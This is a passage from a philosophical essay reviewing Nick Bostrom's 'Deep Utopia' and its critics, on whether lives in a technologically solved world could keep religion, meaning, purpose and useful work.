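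Davis lists seeking enchantment among the purposes the book suggests. Enchantment usually means experiencing the world as full of mystery and significance, and it is unclear how much mystery would remain in a solved world.

### Could superintelligence spoil religion?

Alexander thinks that utopia could undermine religious purpose. Once everyone has an IQ of one billion, they might work out which religion is true. If none is true, religious purpose disappears. If one is, he thinks the result would be almost as bad, because people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved and going to church would feel like doing their taxes. He also asks how people could pray when they had no unmet needs, or confess when neurotechnology could remove their sinfulness.

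Some believers would deny that intelligence could settle the matter. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that lower beings can understand higher things only if a higher being reveals them. On this view a superintelligence is still a creature, so it too would need revelation. This reply works only for truths beyond reason. It would not protect a religion if the superintelligence found a contradiction in its doctrines or proved that its scriptures were forged.

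Believers could also deny that certainty would spoil worship. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, held that people love God in proportion to how well they know him. Bostrom mentions in the Clearer Thinking interview that some traditions picture heaven as the contemplation of God's perfect goodness, with love and happiness as the result. Paying taxes is dreary partly because people don't love the tax office, but believers expect the blessed in heaven to love God and so not to be bored by worship, even though they have no doubts left.

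People with no unmet needs could still give thanks in prayer. They could also still confess past sins, since removing an inclination to sin does not undo them. But a religion that values the struggle against temptation would lose something if its members used technology to remove temptation, and it might have to forbid the procedure.

Bostrom could also reply by drawing on a remark he made to Bi about philosophical questions in general. People with very long lives might not want all the answers at once. Ignorance could become scarce, so they might save some of it. A religious community could likewise agree not to ask the machines about God. Alexander wonders about going further, with zones where people who regret learning the answer have it erased from their minds. Such faith looks fragile, because these people would be declining to look at a proof they could have, whereas ordinary believers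 trust God without proof because they have none.

If the answer were that God does not exist, believers would have no reply, but Bostrom could appeal to tradition. Many secular Jews already fast on Yom Kippur without believing that God commanded it. Their descendants might continue to fast for their ancestors' sake, which is a weaker reason than God's command but does not depend on theology.

All these proposals assume that people would be worse off without a purpose. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger argument than his main ones. If people would be better off without this attachment, a solved world may deprive them of nothing they need. The blogger expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would feel very differently about having a purpose.

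The suggestion is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition, which ties meaning to purpose. A Buddhist monk who spends decades learning to let go of craving appears to have an encompassing purpose and a serious reason for it. If he succeeds, he may no longer have a purpose or want one. A defender of the definition could say that his life is then good but not meaningful, and the monk might accept this.

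## Bostrom's verdict on utopian lives and its critics

Hammerton finds two reasons for optimism in the book. First, Bostrom could say that utopian lives might be very good without being meaningful, because they might be rich enough in other ways to make up for a shortage of meaning. Second, there may be no shortage, since on Bostrom's own definition people can find meaning in loving and appreciating the good.

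Each claim could be true without the other. If Bostrom's definition is wrong, other goods might still make utopian lives well worth living. But that argument assumes that meaning is one good among several and that enough of the others can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks a life without meaning is not worth living, however pleasant, will reject the argument.

Bostrom does not press either claim very hard. He told Clearer Thinking that he was "ultimately optimistic about the possibility" of a wonderful existence in a post-instrumental world, but that people might have to give up some of their values or fundamentally rethink them. He also said that the book was not meant to sell utopia.

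### Goods that could make up for lost meaning

Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom defends against futility with what Bostrom calls "five rings of defence", the first of which is pleasure. Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that many of them would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures mature technology could offer. Alexander imagines a walk through the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity.

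The second layer is "experience texture", Bostrom's term for the thoughts and perceptions that accompany a pleasure. People can take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, and technology could make them better at all three. Alexander suggests that utopians might acquire the judgement of a great literary critic and then move on to works that no present human could understand.

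Over a very long life, such experiences might run out. Bostrom responds by distinguishing how interesting an experience is from how enjoyable it is. A reader might run out of interesting things to find in Shakespeare after some decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. His lecturer also admits that he probably can't interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Adults learn more slowly than babies relative to what they already know, yet few people think life has been getting worse since infancy. The lecturer hopes that his students' more sophisticated minds make up for the lost interest, and the same might be true for utopians.

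The third layer is activity people enjoy for its own sake, such as dancing or walking a dog. The last two layers, artificial purposes and sociocultural entanglement, give people something to strive for, so they may add meaning as well as compensate for its absence.

Bostrom says little in the book about another benefit of utopia, the end of the terrible things that people and animals now suffer, but he told Clearer Thinking that this alone might be reason enough to want a solved world. It is probably the least controversial point in utopia's favour, though it has no bearing on whether lives there would be meaningful.

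Alexander doubts that anyone can yet picture how these goods would fit together. After finishing the book, he was not sure he could write a story about utopians whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. He thinks Bostrom should have tried, since the book is full of short fiction, none of which seems to be set in utopia. A good life may make a dull story, because stories depend on trouble. But a story would also have to show how someone spends an ordinary day, which a list of goods does not do.

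### The dean and the missing answer

The lecturer never says what the meaning of life is. A dean stops his final lecture before he gets to it, and his students remark that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery". One reviewer, whom Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, complained that after a long build-up Bostrom leaves the question unanswered "with an abrupt oops, out of time on page 427". The reviewer also thought Bostrom surveys every possible answer to avoid the harder work of making specific predictions.

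The ending is obviously a joke, since the students are making fun of the book they appear in. Bostrom's choice of a dean to interrupt him may also be a private joke, because a few weeks after publication his institute at Oxford announced that it was closing and blamed "administrative headwinds". That does not explain why he wanted an interruption in the first place.

His interviews suggest a serious reason. Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom thinks the answer might one day come from enhanced humans or a sufficiently advanced AI, and that we might need bigger brains to understand it. In 2025 Bostrom told Bi that he had thought since his late teens that philosophy has a deadline, after which better minds will make present efforts obsolete. He had therefore preferred to work on questions where it matters whether we have the answer now or in a few hundred years, and the meaning of life in a solved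 world does not seem to be one of them.

However, the people Bostrom hopes to prepare for choosing a future, perhaps in an AI company or a government, would need some idea of what makes a life good. Bostrom answers that their conclusions may depend heavily on the attitude they start with, so he wants to encourage generosity, open-mindedness and playfulness. He worries that they might otherwise settle for a "cached thought", and a confident ending to the book could have given them one.

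Bostrom therefore more likely joked because he had chosen to hold back an answer about the meaning of life than because he was evading the question. That reticence excuses him from announcing an answer, but not from defending the claims he does make. He comes closest to answering when he writes, in a line Cuthbertson quotes, that we should ask about the optimal trajectory rather than the optimal state. On this approach, whether utopians end up with purposes like ours might matter less than whether they outgrow them in a good way.

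### How much meaning is worth

Hammerton mainly criticizes the claim about compensation. Suppose a utopian has far more joy but less meaning than a nurse today. To say which has the better life, we need to know how much joy makes up for a given loss of meaning, and Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh the two.

People can often compare lives without such an account. Almost any parent would accept a cure for a child's painful illness, even if caring for that child gave the parent's life most of its meaning. When the gain is huge and the loss modest, very different ways of weighing them lead to the same verdict. Bostrom can argue that the gains in utopia are huge, and that his conclusion holds unless meaning is worth vastly more than everything else.

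This reply works only if the loss is modest. Many people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, however pleasant the experiences it offered, so they evidently think some losses are too great for pleasure to make up for. Some would refuse because the machine's users have no real friends, which is less of a worry in utopia, where friends would be real. But the objection that the users don't accomplish anything is more of a threat to utopia, because utopians would accomplish little that machines couldn't have done for them.

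Hammerton also objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend his definition of meaning against rival theories. He suggests Bostrom might reply that technical value theory was never the purpose of the book. That is a reasonable defence of the book, but it doesn't help Bostrom's argument that utopian lives could be meaningful on at least one plausible theory. He needs only one theory for this, but he does need to show that it is plausible. Metz tests theories of meaning against lives that nearly everyone considers meaningful, and someone could test Bostrom's the same way. A good place to start would be its odd implication that a purpose can be the meaning of a person's life even if they never pursue it.

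### Whether meaning depends on being needed

The philosopher Agatonović (2025) argues that the thought experiment overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and meaning. He holds that people have traditionally realised themselves through work, and that a world of autonomous machines might leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas. Bostrom deliberately removes work to see what remains, so he hardly overlooks it. But if the connection is intrinsic, nothing could replace work, and Bostrom is wrong to think that utopians' lives could be meaningful.

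How serious the objection is depends on what counts as work. Work can't just be paid employment, because bringing up one's own children is unpaid and can be very meaningful. If it means any skilled effort, utopians could still work, for example by growing roses. The objection is most serious if work means effort that other people need.

The young Karl Marx held a view of this kind. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that in Marx's 1844 notebooks people come to recognise others in themselves by producing what those others need, and so fully realise their human nature. Lederman, who discusses *Deep Utopia* directly, accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world without such work would have lost something, but he denies that it would be a worse world.

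One of Lederman's reasons is that most work is bad for the people who do it. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who cycled to Tibet and back and then spent his time reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. Luo's 2021 post defending "lying flat" resonated with overworked young people across China. Lederman also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

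The charge of narcissism is fair against anyone who wants diseases to continue so that doctors have something to do. But a doctor can be delighted that a disease is gone and still find that her life has less meaning than before. Lederman does not deny this. He argues that love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects would "more than compensate" for the loss. He therefore agrees with Bostrom about compensation, though he doesn't explain how to weigh these goods either. He also concedes part of Agatonović's claim about meaning.

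Lederman also argues that the loss would be smaller than it looks. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved the suffering of his own species. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, not because it came first. This should comfort utopians who wanted to be first, but not those who wanted to save patients, since machines would already have saved them. Lederman is also less sure than Bostrom that love would require parents to step aside. Many of a child's needs are small, and the value of helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

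Lederman still dreads the end of necessary work, and he compares the feeling to grief for the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Alpine valley. Older people there mourn the dialects, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. If people can reasonably grieve for something without being worse off overall, dread of a solved world is weak evidence that it would be a bad one. Lederman attributes much of his dread to a professional American culture that has made work central to people's identities.

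That admission partly confirms Hanson's complaint that Bostrom asks his question about people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Hanson compares futurists who project their own values onto the distant future with people in the Soviet Union who supposedly expected intelligent aliens to be communists. But the complaint also helps Bostrom's case, because if only one class in one period fears being useless, utopia has less to make up for.

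Bostrom's range of values is also wider than Hanson suggests. His quiet values include honouring ancestors and keeping up traditions, which are not special concerns of left-wing academics. He has good reason to leave out the pleasure of conquest, because real conquest requires victims. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night, so a utopian could, given enough time, have descendants as numerous as the stars. Even so, a verdict about which goods compensate for which losses should draw on the views of more kinds of people than Bostrom's probable readers.

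The argument that other sources of meaning can make up for lost ones is least convincing for people who live through the change. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, mentions *Deep Utopia* but considers a nearer period than its distant future, when AI has destroyed many jobs and society has not yet adapted. Scripter argues that people's histories shape what can give their lives meaning, so the existence of other sources, even better ones, may not help them. A translator who has built her life around her languages for thirty years may find nothing comparable in gardening, however much it means to her neighbour. Autopotency could remove her attachment to translation, but it might also remove part of who she is.

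People born in a solved world would not have this problem, because they would never have built their lives around work that was needed. Scripter's argument therefore shows that their lives, even if better than ours, would not compensate the translator for what she had lost, but not that their lives would be worse than ours.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, responds to Bostrom by denying that striving would become unnecessary. Evolution needs only heritable traits and differences in how fast their bearers reproduce. Once an AI can copy itself and pass on a stable design, its descendants may multiply exponentially and compete with other lineages for resources. Those resources would be finite even if our descendants used 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light. Schwitzgebel expects much cooperation, but he thinks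 there would always be something difficult and important to strive for.

Bostrom could answer that a well-governed world would restrict reproduction. He told Clearer Thinking that the arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the most likely route to a world coordinated at the highest level. Schwitzgebel considers futures without competition unstable, since a single lineage that escaped control could restart it. Even if he is right, competition would restore purpose only to those able to compete, and most humans would not be. In his own example, someone who wants an inch of ground has to wrestle a superintelligence for it, and a person of ordinary abilities would be no use in that fight. The competition might also use up the abundance on which Bostrom's compensating goods depend.

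### Present lives by the same standard

The critics usually compare utopia with a life in which people are useful. The strictest standard of purpose requires a unique and interesting contribution that directly affects many living people. Alexander concludes that utopians probably couldn't meet it, but that most people don't meet it now. He says most of us are "just sort of getting by" rather than transforming society, and utopians could do the same while enjoying constant bliss.

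If the strictest standard is correct, most people today lack the highest kind of purpose, so they would lose none of it by moving to utopia, and they would gain everything else on Bostrom's list. This answers people who reject utopia because nobody there could be a Mandela, unless they also accept that nearly everyone's life today is missing something essential. It does not show that utopian lives would be meaningful, because present and utopian lives could both fail the standard.

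Utopia compares less well with present life on a more modest standard, which requires only that a person make a real difference to somebody. A man who repairs boilers fails the strictest test, but a family whose heating he restores on a January night would have been cold without him. Millions of people do something like this every week. In a solved world the boiler would never break, and he would have to look for someone who wanted something from him in particular. Alexander's observation therefore does not count heavily against present lives, because most people would think that a standard the repairman fails is too strict. Utopia puts at risk the ordinary usefulness that most people already have, and sociocultural entanglement would have to replace it.
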